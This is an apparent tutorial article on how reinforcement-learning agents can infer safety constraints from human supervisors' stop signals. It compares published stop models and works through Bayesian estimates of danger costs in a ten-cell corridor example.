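# Learning Safety Constraints from Human Stop Signals in Reinforcement Learning

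## What is a stop signal, and what is the agent trying to learn from it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. When it learns from stop signals, a human supervisor watches it act, often through a robot or a vehicle, and can halt it before it does harm. The agent uses these halts to infer what the supervisor considers dangerous. A stop signal ends the agent's current run but doesn't indicate what the agent should have done instead.

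In June 2025, Tesla was testing robotaxis with an employee, the safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. Carrier Management (2025) described a video in which the monitor stops the car as a delivery truck ahead starts backing up. According to Futurism, the car was turning in to drop off its passenger and the truck was reversing into the same spot when the monitor tapped "Stop In Lane" on the touchscreen.

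Suppose a learning agent had been driving. Its records would show the camera images, its speed, its steering commands and when the halt came, but not why. The truck is the obvious reason, but the monitor might have been worried about the passenger or a cyclist whom the cameras missed. The agent also can't know what would have happened without the halt. The car or the truck driver may have braked half a second later. The agent therefore can't check the monitor's decision against an outcome.

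### States, actions, rewards and limits

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The study trained a two-seater electric vehicle to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, with a safety driver on board. The state is the situation the agent faces at one time step, which for this car was a single camera image together with its speed and steering angle. The action is what the agent does next, in this case a steering command and a target speed. The policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. Kendall and colleagues set the reward to forward speed and ended the run when the driver took control, so the total amounted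 to the distance the car covered without help.

Agents usually discount. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that lies t steps ahead by γᵗ. At the value Kendall and colleagues used, 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. Add the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and the whole is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The usual goal is the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

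J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Danger gets a ledger of its own. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, write c(s, a) for a non-negative number that measures how dangerous action a is in state s; call it the danger cost. In a constrained Markov decision process the agent maximises reward as before, but only over policies that keep expected danger under a limit d:

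maximise J(π) subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The limit d applies to the average cost, so individual runs can still violate the constraint. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes this point using the example of a process that must stay below a maximum temperature. If entering a hazard costs 1 and we ignore discounting, a limit of 0.1 allows the agent to enter it in one run out of ten. Only d = 0 forbids the hazard outright, because costs are never negative and the average can be zero only if no run incurs a cost.

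If danger is subtracted from the reward instead of limited, the agent will accept danger whenever the gain is large enough. If a shortcut through a hazard earns 5 extra points and the penalty is 3, the best policy takes the shortcut every time, whereas under a limit of zero no gain makes the shortcut admissible. The literature does not always keep the two approaches separate. Poletti and colleagues pose their problem as a constrained one, but their agent updates its policy by maximising reward minus its current estimate of the danger, so it can still trade danger for reward.

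In the textbook problem, the designer gives the agent both the cost function c and the threshold d. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) stresses that neither may be available in practice, since someone has to specify them first. In the stop-signal problem, the agent observes its reward directly but not the constraint or the supervisor's reasoning, and it tries to learn c.

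A supervisor who stops the agent in time lets it learn about c without causing the harm. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent that learns purely from experience, without a predictive model of its surroundings or prior knowledge, will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. The agent may also have no sensor for the harm. For example, a delivery robot could scratch a parked car without detecting it.

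### Stops and other interventions

Saunders and colleagues distinguish several things that people commonly call "stepping in." In their scheme, a person watches every action the agent proposes. When an action looks catastrophic, the person blocks it, sends a safe action to the environment in its place, and replaces the reward with a penalty. The replacement action is an instruction, and the penalty can vary with the mistake, such as 10 for one and 1 for another. A stop signal includes neither an instruction nor a graded penalty, so a tap on the touchscreen is the same whether the danger is a scuffed bumper or a child in the road.

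An agent usually loses reward when it is stopped. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, study emergency stops that end a run with no further reward. Rewards in their setting are never negative, so the agent loses whatever it would still have earned. The size of that loss depends on how much of the run was left. An agent stopped early for a minor problem can lose more than one stopped near the end for a serious one, so the loss is not a reliable measure of danger.

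A correction gives the agent more information than a stop does. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) describe a person who pushes a moving robot off its course. From the direction and size of the push, the robot can construct a whole path that the person would apparently have preferred. From a stop, it can construct only one alternative, staying where it is for the rest of the time available. In their account, the person who presses the button prefers standing still to the path the robot was on. This is only weak evidence that the person wants the robot to stand still. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) make the same point in general terms in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. The agent learns that a behaviour should not continue, but many different behaviours, some of them useless, would have avoided the stop.

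In a takeover, the supervisor halts the agent and then acts in its place. Futurism reports one from the same Tesla trial, in which a safety monitor took over a robotaxi that had just dropped off its passenger. The designer decides whether the agent learns only from the halt or also treats the supervisor's driving as a demonstration. In the 2018 experiment, the safety driver physically took over and steered the car back to the centre of the lane for the next run. That steering was not part of the training run, and the algorithm used only the fact that the run had ended, so the takeover served as a stop signal for the agent.

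### Whose danger?

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of stopping powers in engineering and law, takes the escalator as its simplest case. Anyone can press the emergency button without explaining why, although the abrupt stop can injure riders, and London's railway byelaws provide a fine for people who press it "without reasonable cause". An agent also receives a halt with no explanation. The halt's only connection to danger is that a person looked at the situation and judged that the agent should be stopped.

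*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that proposes an action whose value to a human is U, which the human knows and the robot does not. The human can let the robot proceed or switch it off. A rational human switches it off exactly when U is negative, so the robot learns the sign of U from the human's choice. If lightning cut the power or the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would also stop, but it would learn nothing about U because neither event depends on U.

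Supervisors also stop machines for reasons other than danger. In Kendall and colleagues' road tests, a run sometimes had to end because other drivers wanted to get past. The safety driver could mark these stops as unrelated to the agent's driving with an "undo" command, which discarded the run and restored the model to its earlier state. Otherwise, the agent would have counted them as its own failures. Ainsworth and colleagues imagine a robot crossing a cluttered room, whose supervisor may halt it for the hazard of hitting furniture or merely for wandering into a room unrelated to the task. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to take over when its progress stalled, which looks more like impatience than alarm.

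Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the human supervisor deems it unacceptable under any circumstances, and they decline to formalise the idea further. Under this definition, the supervisor cannot be wrong about what counts as a catastrophe. This is reasonable for an engineer who has to decide what to block. But a supervisor can still misjudge the distance to a truck or be looking at a phone, so the agent still has to infer what the supervisor thinks from what the supervisor did.

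### A corridor with ten cells

In a toy example, an agent moves through a corridor of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right. It starts each run in cell 1, and its only action is to move one cell right per step. One cell has danger cost 1 and the other nine have danger cost 0. The supervisor knows which cell is dangerous, but the agent cannot detect the danger, even by entering the cell, and loses no reward there. In each cell the supervisor either halts the agent, which returns it to cell 1 for another run, or lets it continue. Because the policy is fixed and the reward is irrelevant, the agent's only task is to infer which cell is dangerous from the supervisor's decisions.

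The agent receives only a record of where it was and was not stopped, such as no stop in cells 1 to 5 and a stop in cell 6. The first five steps are quiet steps, at which the supervisor could have stopped the agent but did not. These steps are also evidence, because a supervisor who saw danger just ahead would presumably have intervened.

Bayesian inference turns such a record into probabilities. The prior is the probability that the agent gives to each hypothesis before it has any evidence; here there are ten hypotheses, one for each cell, and each gets 1/10. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis were true. For cell 7, it is the chance that this supervisor would keep quiet for five cells and then stop the agent in the sixth, supposing that the danger is in cell 7. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis once the evidence is in. To get it, the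 agent multiplies prior by likelihood for each cell, then divides by the sum over all ten so that the results add up to 1:

posterior(k) = prior(k) × likelihood(k) / Σⱼ prior(j) × likelihood(j)

The likelihood depends on how the supervisor decides when to stop the agent. If the supervisor always halts the agent one cell before the danger, the record has likelihood 1 for cell 7 and 0 for every other cell, so the agent concludes that the danger is in cell 7. If the supervisor always reacts one step late, the agent concludes from the same record that the danger is in cell 5, which it has already walked through. If the supervisor ignores the danger and tosses a fair coin in each cell, stopping the agent on heads, the record of five tails and then a head has probability 1/64 wherever the danger is. The likelihoods then cancel, and each cell keeps its prior probability of 1/10.

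More runs would identify the coin-tosser, whose stops would be scattered along the corridor, but would not distinguish the other two supervisors. A prompt supervisor with the danger in cell 7 and a slow one with the danger in cell 5 would both stop the agent in cell 6 on every run. The agent therefore needs an assumption about the supervisor. A stop model is a formula that states this assumption by giving the probability of a stop for each arrangement of danger costs. The agent must also start with some uncertainty about where the danger is. If it initially gave cell 3 a probability of 1, it would learn nothing from any stop, because a prior of zero for the other cells stays at zero whatever the likelihood.

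### Where the idea comes from

This problem grew out of two lines of work. The first treats switching an agent off as evidence of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) did this for a single decision, and Jeon and colleagues (2020) extended the reasoning to whole runs and treated it alongside demonstrations, corrections and other feedback. The second line began with the practical problems of training. Saunders and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to imitate a human's blocking decisions so that the human could stop watching, and Ainsworth and colleagues (2019) used emergency stops to keep an agent from exploring places that a competent expert rarely visits. Poletti and colleagues (2023) cite the second line but not the first, though their method belongs to both, since they model the probability that the supervisor will stop the agent and use Bayesian inference to estimate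 the danger costs from it. Work from 2026 drops assumptions that earlier methods made with little discussion. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) no longer assume that the supervisor steps in as soon as something goes wrong. Pronovost and colleagues no longer assume that an agent that avoids every stop is doing the task well, and they introduce informativeness, a measure of how tightly a pattern of stops narrows down the behaviours that avoid them all.

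## How can a supervisor's decision to stop be written as a probability?

The supervisors in the corridor followed fixed rules. People are less regular, so most stop models assign each step a probability of being stopped, which depends on the danger costs and the agent's behaviour. The probability of a quiet step, meaning one without a stop, is one minus that number. To get the likelihood of a whole record, the agent multiplies the probabilities of the quiet steps by the probability of the stop that ended the run.

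Published formulas differ mainly in what the supervisor is reacting to: future harm, a bad plan, past mistakes, or a robot's lack of progress. The choice matters because the same step without a stop signal can be strong evidence of safety under one formula and no evidence under another.

### Expected danger ahead

Poletti and colleagues tie the decision to harm that has not happened yet:

P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp( −α · E[ Σₜ γₕᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] )

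The sum covers the danger costs the agent would meet if it continued from its present state s under policy π, counting the present step as t = 0. Foresight, γₕ, is the supervisor's own discount factor, which sets how much distant danger counts in the decision. It need not equal the discount factor in the agent's task. Caution, α, is a positive number that sets how readily the supervisor stops for a given amount of expected danger. Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023) call it "worriedness" in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*, a poster on the same work. The exponential keeps the probability of stopping between 0 and 1. The probability is 0 when there is no danger and approaches 1 as the expected danger grows.

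In this example, the hazard is in cell 10 of the corridor and has a danger cost of 1, with α = 1 and γₕ = 0.8. Cell 5 is five steps from the hazard, so the expected danger there is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and the probability of a stop is 1 − exp(−0.33), or about 0.28.

| Cell | Expected danger | Probability of a stop in this cell | Share of all runs that end here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 13% |
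| 3 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 13% |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 9% |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 2% |

The last column depends on how often the supervisor decides. In the algorithm that Tschiatschek and colleagues give, the supervisor makes a fresh decision at every time step, so the probabilities of continuing multiply. An agent that has reached cell 5 gets through cells 5 to 10 without a stop with probability 0.72 × 0.66 × 0.60 × 0.53 × 0.45 × 0.37, which is about 0.025. Although the supervisor is fairly unlikely to stop the agent at any single step in the first few cells, over half of all runs end before cell 5, and only about 3% reach the hazard.

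The length of a time step therefore matters a good deal. If the supervisor decides twice in each cell instead of once, with the same chance of stopping in that cell each time, the probability of getting through cells 5 to 10 falls from 2.5% to about 0.06%, although the corridor and the supervisor's attitude to danger are unchanged. Halving α would restore the old figure. Caution is thus a rate per decision, and a value fitted to a robot that acts once a second will be far too high for one that acts ten times a second. Foresight also depends on the length of a step, because it discounts by the step rather than by the second.

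Foresight also has a larger effect than its narrow range of values suggests. Suppose an agent approaches a hazard of cost 1 from far away. With α = 1, the median stop comes four steps before the hazard if γₕ is 0.7, and about 210 steps before it if γₕ is 0.98. Poletti and colleagues tried both values when they compared the formula with when people said they would stop an agent.

In the formula, π is the policy the supervisor believes the agent follows. Suppose the agent can now turn back in cell 9, and the supervisor thinks there is only a one in ten chance that it will walk on into the hazard. The expected danger in cell 5 drops to a tenth of its former value, and the probability of a stop there drops from 0.28 to 0.03. If the agent has learned to turn back but the supervisor hasn't noticed, the probability stays at 0.28. Poletti and colleagues let the supervisor revise this belief after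 each round. But the agent cannot observe the belief, and it records each stop under the policy it was actually running.

A quiet step has probability exp(−α × expected danger). In cell 9 that is 0.45 if the hazard is in cell 10, and 1 if there is no danger ahead. A quiet step is therefore always evidence of safety, and the evidence is strongest where the suspected danger is close. The formula doesn't allow for false alarms. When nothing on the expected path has a danger cost, the probability of a stop is exactly 0, so an agent that relies on this model must attribute an impatient or accidental stop to a danger somewhere ahead. The agent also can't distinguish a more cautious supervisor from a more dangerous environment, because the probabilities depend only on the product of α and the costs. Doubling α and halving every cost leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

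The paper and the poster differ on which quiet steps the agent keeps as evidence of safety. In the paper, the agent's file of safe behaviour holds only runs in which no stop occurred. In the poster's algorithm, the agent adds every quiet step to the file, even if the run later ends in a stop. For the corridor record with five quiet cells and a stop in cell 6, the agent would keep five pieces of evidence under the poster's algorithm and none under the paper's scheme.

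### Standing still or going on

Jeon and colleagues treat the same decision as a choice between two complete runs, one in which the robot stays put from now on and one in which it carries out its planned path. The probability of pressing the button follows the Boltzmann choice model, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(off) = exp(β · r(stay)) / [ exp(β · r(stay)) + exp(β · r(go on)) ]

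Here r is the total reward of a run by the person's own standards, taken to be task reward minus danger cost. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost never picks the worse run. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by assuming that the person settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the probability distributions that satisfy this assumption, the Boltzmann form has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds the least beyond the assumption. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

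The probability of stopping depends only on the difference between the two rewards. When standing still and going on are equally good, it is one half, whatever the value of β. In a corridor with no danger and no reward, both options are worth 0 in every cell, so if the supervisor chooses afresh at each step, the agent completes all ten cells about once in a thousand runs. Under the expected-danger model, it completes them every time. The Boltzmann formula suits a single deliberate choice better than a decision repeated many times a minute.

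The Boltzmann model takes task reward into account, and the expected-danger model does not. Suppose β = 1 and the hazard in cell 10 carries a penalty of 1. If finishing the corridor earns nothing, the probability of a stop is 0.73. If finishing earns 3 points, going on is worth 2 more than standing still, and the probability falls to 0.12. The expected-danger model gives the same stop probabilities in both cases. A supervisor who tolerates some risk for a useful errand, or who halts a harmless robot because it is wasting electricity, therefore fits the Boltzmann model but not the expected-danger model. But a supervisor who considers a danger unacceptable whatever the reward fits the Boltzmann model only if the penalty far exceeds any reward the agent could earn.

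The Boltzmann model also doesn't account for how soon the agent will reach the hazard. Jeon and colleagues add up reward over a fixed stretch of time without discounting, so the probability of a stop is 0.73 in both cell 1 and cell 9. If the corridor is extended by two safe cells, so that the agent would pass through cell 10 and leave, the probability drops to 0.12 in cell 10, the only dangerous cell. This is because standing still there for the remaining three steps incurs a penalty of 3, while going on incurs a penalty of 1. The low probability is sensible for a car on a railway crossing, which stays in danger if it stops, but wrong for a power saw, which becomes harmless when someone switches it off. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to decide what "off" means for the machine in question.

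Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, give the person a longer menu. The person sees the robot's whole plan in advance and chooses one stopping point t out of all the possible ones, including the end of the run:

P(stop at t) = exp(β · r(run up to t)) / Σₖ exp(β · r(run up to k))

With β = 1 and no task reward, the supervisor stops the agent in each of the corridor's nine safe cells with probability about 0.11, and the agent runs on into the hazard with probability about 0.04. If every cell earns 1 point and the hazard subtracts 5, the stop falls in cell 9 with probability 0.62 and in cell 8 with probability 0.23, because a later stop lets the agent collect more reward before the hazard. The supervisor makes a single choice among the stopping points, so a step without a stop is not a separate decision and the probabilities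 do not compound. The number of stopping points still matters, since cutting each safe cell in two roughly halves the chance that the agent reaches the hazard.

Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the planned path is 2 points better than standing still and the person presses the button by mistake. The formula gives this a probability of 0.12 at β = 1, but only about 1 in 22,000 at β = 5, so an agent that assumes β = 5 will infer almost any other reward before it attributes the stop to a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, whereas after a correct choice, no other reward explains the choice better at any β. They advise erring on the low side. Their evidence for stops comes only from simulated people, though, because the seven volunteers in their user study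 gave demonstrations and comparisons. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same framework to emergency stops and other kinds of feedback.

### Errors already made

Both of these models require a supervisor who looks ahead. Zhu and colleagues assume one who keeps a running total of what has already gone wrong. The supervisor considers the present step and the w steps before it, adds up their costs, and intervenes when the total passes a tolerance:

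stop at step t if Σ c(sᵢ, aᵢ) > tolerance, for i from t − w to t

The cost in this formula measures error of any kind, including danger. If a car drifts out of its lane and makes errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on successive steps, a supervisor with a tolerance of 0.5 intervenes at the third step, when the total reaches 0.6. A supervisor with a tolerance of 1.2 intervenes at the fifth, when the total reaches 1.5. If the car instead holds a steady error of 0.08 and the window covers five steps, the total never rises above 0.4, so neither supervisor intervenes, however long the error continues.

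The rule depends only on what has already happened, so it does not require a belief about the agent's policy. However, it cannot describe a supervisor who prevents a sudden harm. In the corridor, only cell 10 has a cost, so the total stays at 0 until the agent is inside the hazard. A supervisor with a tolerance below 1 then stops the agent too late, and one with a tolerance of 1 or more does not stop it at all. The model fits dangers that are preceded by smaller mistakes.

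Under this rule, a step without a stop means that the recent total was no higher than the tolerance, though there may still have been errors. A stop also gives some information about when the errors occurred. If the tolerance has not changed and there was no stop at the previous step, the total has just risen above the tolerance, so the newest error must be larger than the one that dropped out of the window. The stop does not show which of the other steps contributed most.

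Zhu and colleagues also use the tolerance to represent attention, giving a focused supervisor a low tolerance and a distracted one a high tolerance. This does not fully capture distraction, because under the formula even a distracted supervisor stops the run at once if a single error exceeds the tolerance, while someone looking at a phone does not react instantly. Pronovost and colleagues simulate slow reactions more literally in one of their tests. The stop arrives a fixed number of steps after the condition for it is met, or at the last step of the run if the run ends first.

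### The gap to the best action

Pronovost and colleagues' usual stop model concerns a single action. It uses the Q-value, written Q*(s, a), which is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. If a* is the best action available, the rule is

stop if Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, a) > tolerance

The tolerance is now the largest loss the supervisor will accept from one action. The rule counts task reward and danger together if the reward that defines Q* includes both.

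In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use a noisy version. Their supervisor intervenes with a high probability, such as 0.95, when the gap exceeds the tolerance, and with the remaining probability, 0.05, when it does not. They compare the agent's action with the one the supervisor would have taken, which need not be the best. They also allow the supervisor to judge better than they act, as a person who parks badly can still recognise bad parking. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not fully represent real people, so they also run tests with a human operator.

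With these numbers, a stop is 19 times as likely after a bad action as after an acceptable one. The error rate again applies to each step, so the chance of at least one needless stop grows with the number of steps. It is 40% over ten faultless steps and nearly 100% over 200.

The action gap can be 0 even when the agent is heading for danger. In the corridor, the agent has only one possible action, so that action is also the best one. The gap is therefore 0 in every cell, and a supervisor who follows the deterministic rule never presses the button. The same holds for a car whose brakes have failed, if every available action is equally disastrous. If the corridor agent can also wait in place, and the run ends in cell 10, moving from cell 4 to cell 5 still has a gap of 0, because an agent that acts perfectly afterwards can wait in cell 5. The first action with a gap above 0 is the step from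 cell 9 into the hazard. The rule therefore predicts a stop at the last moment when the danger can be avoided, even if the supervisor can see that the agent won't wait. The expected-danger model instead uses the policy that the supervisor expects the agent to follow, and it predicts most stops much earlier.

A quiet step shows only that the action was nearly as good as the alternatives, not how dangerous the situation was. A long series of small mistakes, each within the tolerance, produces no stop, though the accumulated-error rule would eventually trigger one if the errors came close enough together.

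Pronovost and colleagues treat the action gap as one case of a general function φ(s, a), which gives the probability of a stop for each state and action. If the supervisor cannot see the actions, φ depends on the state alone. For a simulated moon lander, they replace the gap with a physical rule under which the supervisor intervenes when the craft descends too fast near the ground. The supervisor never intervenes otherwise, so the absence of a stop high above the surface gives the agent no information.

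### What the supervisor expects the robot to do

In all the gap formulas, the supervisor's decision depends on the action the agent actually takes, but a person supervising a moving robot usually has to decide before seeing that action. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) build this into their formula in *MILE* (Model-based Intervention Learning). In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. The person steps in because they predict that the robot will knock the jar over, and would be less likely to step in if the jar were plastic.

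The formula has three ingredients. The first is what the person would do in the robot's place, which Korkmaz and Bıyık describe by a Boltzmann policy π_h that favours actions with high Q-values. Another is the person's mental model of the robot, π̂, which gives the probability of each action the robot might take next. The last is the effort of intervening. If the person has action a in mind, then

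P(intervene | s, a) = Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − effort )

where a′ is the robot's next action as the mental model predicts it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. Averaging over the actions that the person might have in mind gives the overall probability of an intervention in state s. Statisticians call a model of this shape a probit model.

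Some invented numbers show how the probability of an intervention changes. Suppose a careful movement near a glass jar is worth 0, a careless one is worth −3, and the effort of intervening is 1. If the supervisor expects the robot to be careless with probability 0.8, the probability of an intervention is 0.88. For a plastic jar, where a careless movement is worth only −0.5, it is 0.22. For the glass jar with a supervisor who trusts the robot and expects carelessness with probability 0.1, it is 0.23. An agent that sees few interventions near jars may therefore be dealing with unbreakable jars or with a trusting supervisor, and its records would be almost identical in either case.

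The effort term also fixes the weakness in the Boltzmann choice between standing still and going on. When the effort is 0, the person intervenes with probability 0.5 even if the robot's expected action is exactly as good as their own. An effort of 1 lowers that probability to 0.16, and an effort of 2 lowers it to 0.02.

Korkmaz and Bıyık do not need to know the Q-values, because in a Boltzmann policy with β = 1 the difference between two Q-values equals the difference between the two actions' log-probabilities. They can therefore rewrite the whole formula in terms of π_h and π̂. They represent each with a neural network and train both together. One part of the training penalises wrong predictions of whether the person intervened at each step, and steps without an intervention count as much as steps with one. The other part fits π_h to the actions the person took after intervening. The robot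 then uses π_h as its new policy and discards the mental model, π̂. This procedure does not produce danger costs. The robot learns how the person would act, so it learns about danger only through what the person avoids.

A stop signal alone would supply the first part of this training but not the second, because a stop includes no corrective action. Korkmaz and Bıyık always had both, so their experiments do not show whether the timing of interventions would be enough by itself.

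They first tested the method on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After one round of 15 runs with interventions, MILE had or tied for the highest success rate on every task. With repeated rounds on the drawer and peg tasks, the robot matched the simulated expert within ten rounds and then surpassed it. However, these comparisons favour MILE, because the simulated supervisor that all the methods learned from used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene.

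A test on a real robot arm avoids that problem. The arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole with very little clearance, and a human operator could take over with a game controller. After four rounds of three runs each, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods used for comparison barely improved. Ten volunteers then supervised the same task. Each first watched three runs of the robot's initial policy, which had learned from 120 human demonstrations but could not yet complete the task. The volunteers intervened at about 30 to 40% of the steps, so always predicting no intervention would have been right 60 to 70% of the time. MILE's formula predicted their interventions better than this, and better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds without any theory of why people intervene.

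That is decent evidence that the structure of the formula helps, but weaker evidence for the psychological reading of its parts. Korkmaz and Bıyık set the effort by hand for each task, at 3 for the spacecraft, 150 for the button and 70 for the real arm. They also stretched the normal distribution by a different factor each time. Both adjustments were needed because the logarithms of the action probabilities vary in scale from task to task, so the numbers have little to do with how hard it is to pick up a controller. With the real arm's settings, an effort of 70 and a spread of 100, the formula gives an intervention probability of about 0.24 even when the person's action is no better than the one they expect from the robot.

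Korkmaz and Bıyık also list as limitations their assumptions that the person's mental model of the robot is accurate and that the decision to stop depends only on the current state. In their simulations, they relaxed the second assumption by including the three previous steps in the state description, but a person who waits to see whether the robot recovers still doesn't fit this assumption.

### Stalled progress

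*Q-OIL* brings time back in. Its formula compares the value of the present state, V*(sₜ), with the value k steps earlier, where V* is the reward to be expected from a state if the robot acts perfectly from there on:

P(intervene) = p₁ if V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and p₂ otherwise

The threshold δ separates adequate progress from stalling, and p₁ is larger than p₂. *Q-OIL* fitted k and δ to records of people supervising simulated robots, using the same values for all participants and tasks, and based p₁ and p₂ on how often those people intervened. It also found that the quality of the robot's current action barely distinguished moments when people took over from other moments, which is evidence against the action-gap rule as a description of these supervisors.

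The formula evaluates past behaviour, but it does so using V*, which measures the future reward available under optimal play. If a robot slides towards a situation from which even optimal play will earn less, V* falls before any harm occurs, and an intervention becomes likely. The supervisor intervenes just as often when the robot stands still in perfect safety, because it is making no progress. An agent that interpreted that intervention using the expected-danger model would wrongly infer a hazard. A step without an intervention indicates that the robot was making progress, but it may still have been in considerable danger.

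The table compares the formulas. "Allows error" refers to whether the supervisor can act against the formula's own standard, by missing a reason to stop or by stopping without one.

| Stop model | Looks forward or backward | Needs the agent's policy | Counts task reward | Allows error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected danger | Forward | Yes, as the supervisor imagines it | No | Missed dangers only |
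| Boltzmann choice: stay or go on | Forward | Yes, as a planned path | Yes | Both kinds, fewer as β rises |
| Boltzmann choice of stopping point | Forward, over the whole plan | Yes, as a planned path | Yes | Both kinds, fewer as β rises |
| Accumulated error | Backward, over a window | No | Only if poor performance counts as error | No |
| Action gap, deterministic | Forward, assuming perfect behaviour after this action | Only the present action | Yes | No |
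| Action gap, noisy | Forward, from the present action | Only the present action | Yes | Both kinds, at a fixed rate |
| MILE | Forward, from the present state | Yes, as the supervisor's guess at the next action | Yes | Both kinds |
| Stalled progress | Backward, comparing forward-looking values | No | Yes | Both kinds, at fixed rates |

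## How does an agent work back from stops to dangerous states?

Suppose the supervisor lets the agent walk through cells 1 to 3 of the corridor and stops it in cell 4. One of the ten cells holds a hazard with danger cost 1, and the agent starts by giving each cell a 1/10 probability of holding it. The agent assumes the expected-danger model with α = 1, in which the chance of a stop grows with the discounted danger ahead. To score a cell, the agent supposes that the hazard is there and multiplies the probabilities of no stop in each of cells 1 to 3 and a stop in cell 4.

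If the hazard is in cell 8 and γₕ = 0.8, the expected danger is 0.21 in cell 1, 0.26 in cell 2 and 0.33 in cell 3, so the probabilities of no stop in those cells are 0.81, 0.77 and 0.72. In cell 4, the expected danger is 0.41 and the probability of a stop is 0.34. Multiplying the four probabilities gives cell 8 a score of 0.151. Cells 1 to 3 score 0 because a hazard there would already be behind the agent, and the model never produces a stop without danger ahead. The agent then divides each score by the sum of all ten to get the posterior.

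| Cell with the hazard | Posterior if γₕ = 0.8 | Posterior if γₕ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.544 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.299 |
| 6 | 0.147 | 0.108 |
| 7 | 0.159 | 0.034 |
| 8 | 0.163 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 0.159 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 0.001 |

A nearby hazard makes the stop in cell 4 more probable but the three steps without a stop less probable. For a far-sighted supervisor, the two effects nearly cancel, so the posterior is almost flat, with a slight peak at cell 8. A supervisor with γₕ = 0.3 hardly reacts to anything more than two cells away, so three steps without a stop are unsurprising and the cause of the stop is probably close. The agent gives cells 4 and 5 a combined probability of 0.84 for this supervisor and 0.22 for the far-sighted one, even though it has seen the same four steps.

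### The cost of a single hazard

Now suppose the agent knows that the hazard is in cell 10 but not how dangerous it is. The expected danger at any step is the hazard's unknown cost c multiplied by the discounted exposure x, which is known. In cell 4 the hazard is six steps away, so x = 0.8⁶, or about 0.26.

An exponential distribution is a natural prior for a cost that cannot be negative. It gives small costs more probability than large ones:

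prior(c) = λ exp(−λc)

Its mean is 1/λ. Each quiet step multiplies this by exp(−αcx), and because exponents add, the result is another exponential. If the exposures of all the quiet steps add up to X, then

posterior(c) ∝ exp(−Λc), where Λ = λ + αX

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The new mean, 1/Λ, is smaller than the old one, so each quiet step shrinks the estimated cost slightly, though never to zero.

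A stop at exposure y multiplies the posterior by 1 − exp(−αcy). This factor is 0 at c = 0, which rules out a harmless hazard, and it levels off at 1 for large c. After one stop the posterior is a difference between two exponentials, exp(−Λc) − exp(−(Λ + αy)c), and its mean is

1/Λ + 1/(Λ + αy)

With λ = 1 and α = 1, the agent starts with an estimate of 1. The three quiet steps in cells 1 to 3 lower it to 0.66, and the stop in cell 4 raises it to 1.23. For a given set of quiet steps, a stop raises the estimate most when the exposure is small. The estimate nearly doubles when y is close to 0, since the two terms are almost equal. When y is very large, the second term vanishes and the estimate hardly moves, because the supervisor would have stopped the agent for almost any cost.

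When αcy is small, 1 − exp(−αcy) is close to αcy, so each stop multiplies the posterior by c. After n stops the posterior is proportional to cⁿ exp(−Λc), a Gamma distribution with mean (n + 1)/Λ. In the example, this approximation gives 1.32 instead of the exact 1.23. Poletti and colleagues use an exponential prior and a Gamma posterior, but the Gamma posterior follows from their stop model only when αcy is small. At αcy = 3 the true factor is 0.95 and the approximation is 3, so a Gamma posterior overstates the cost when stops come close to serious hazards.

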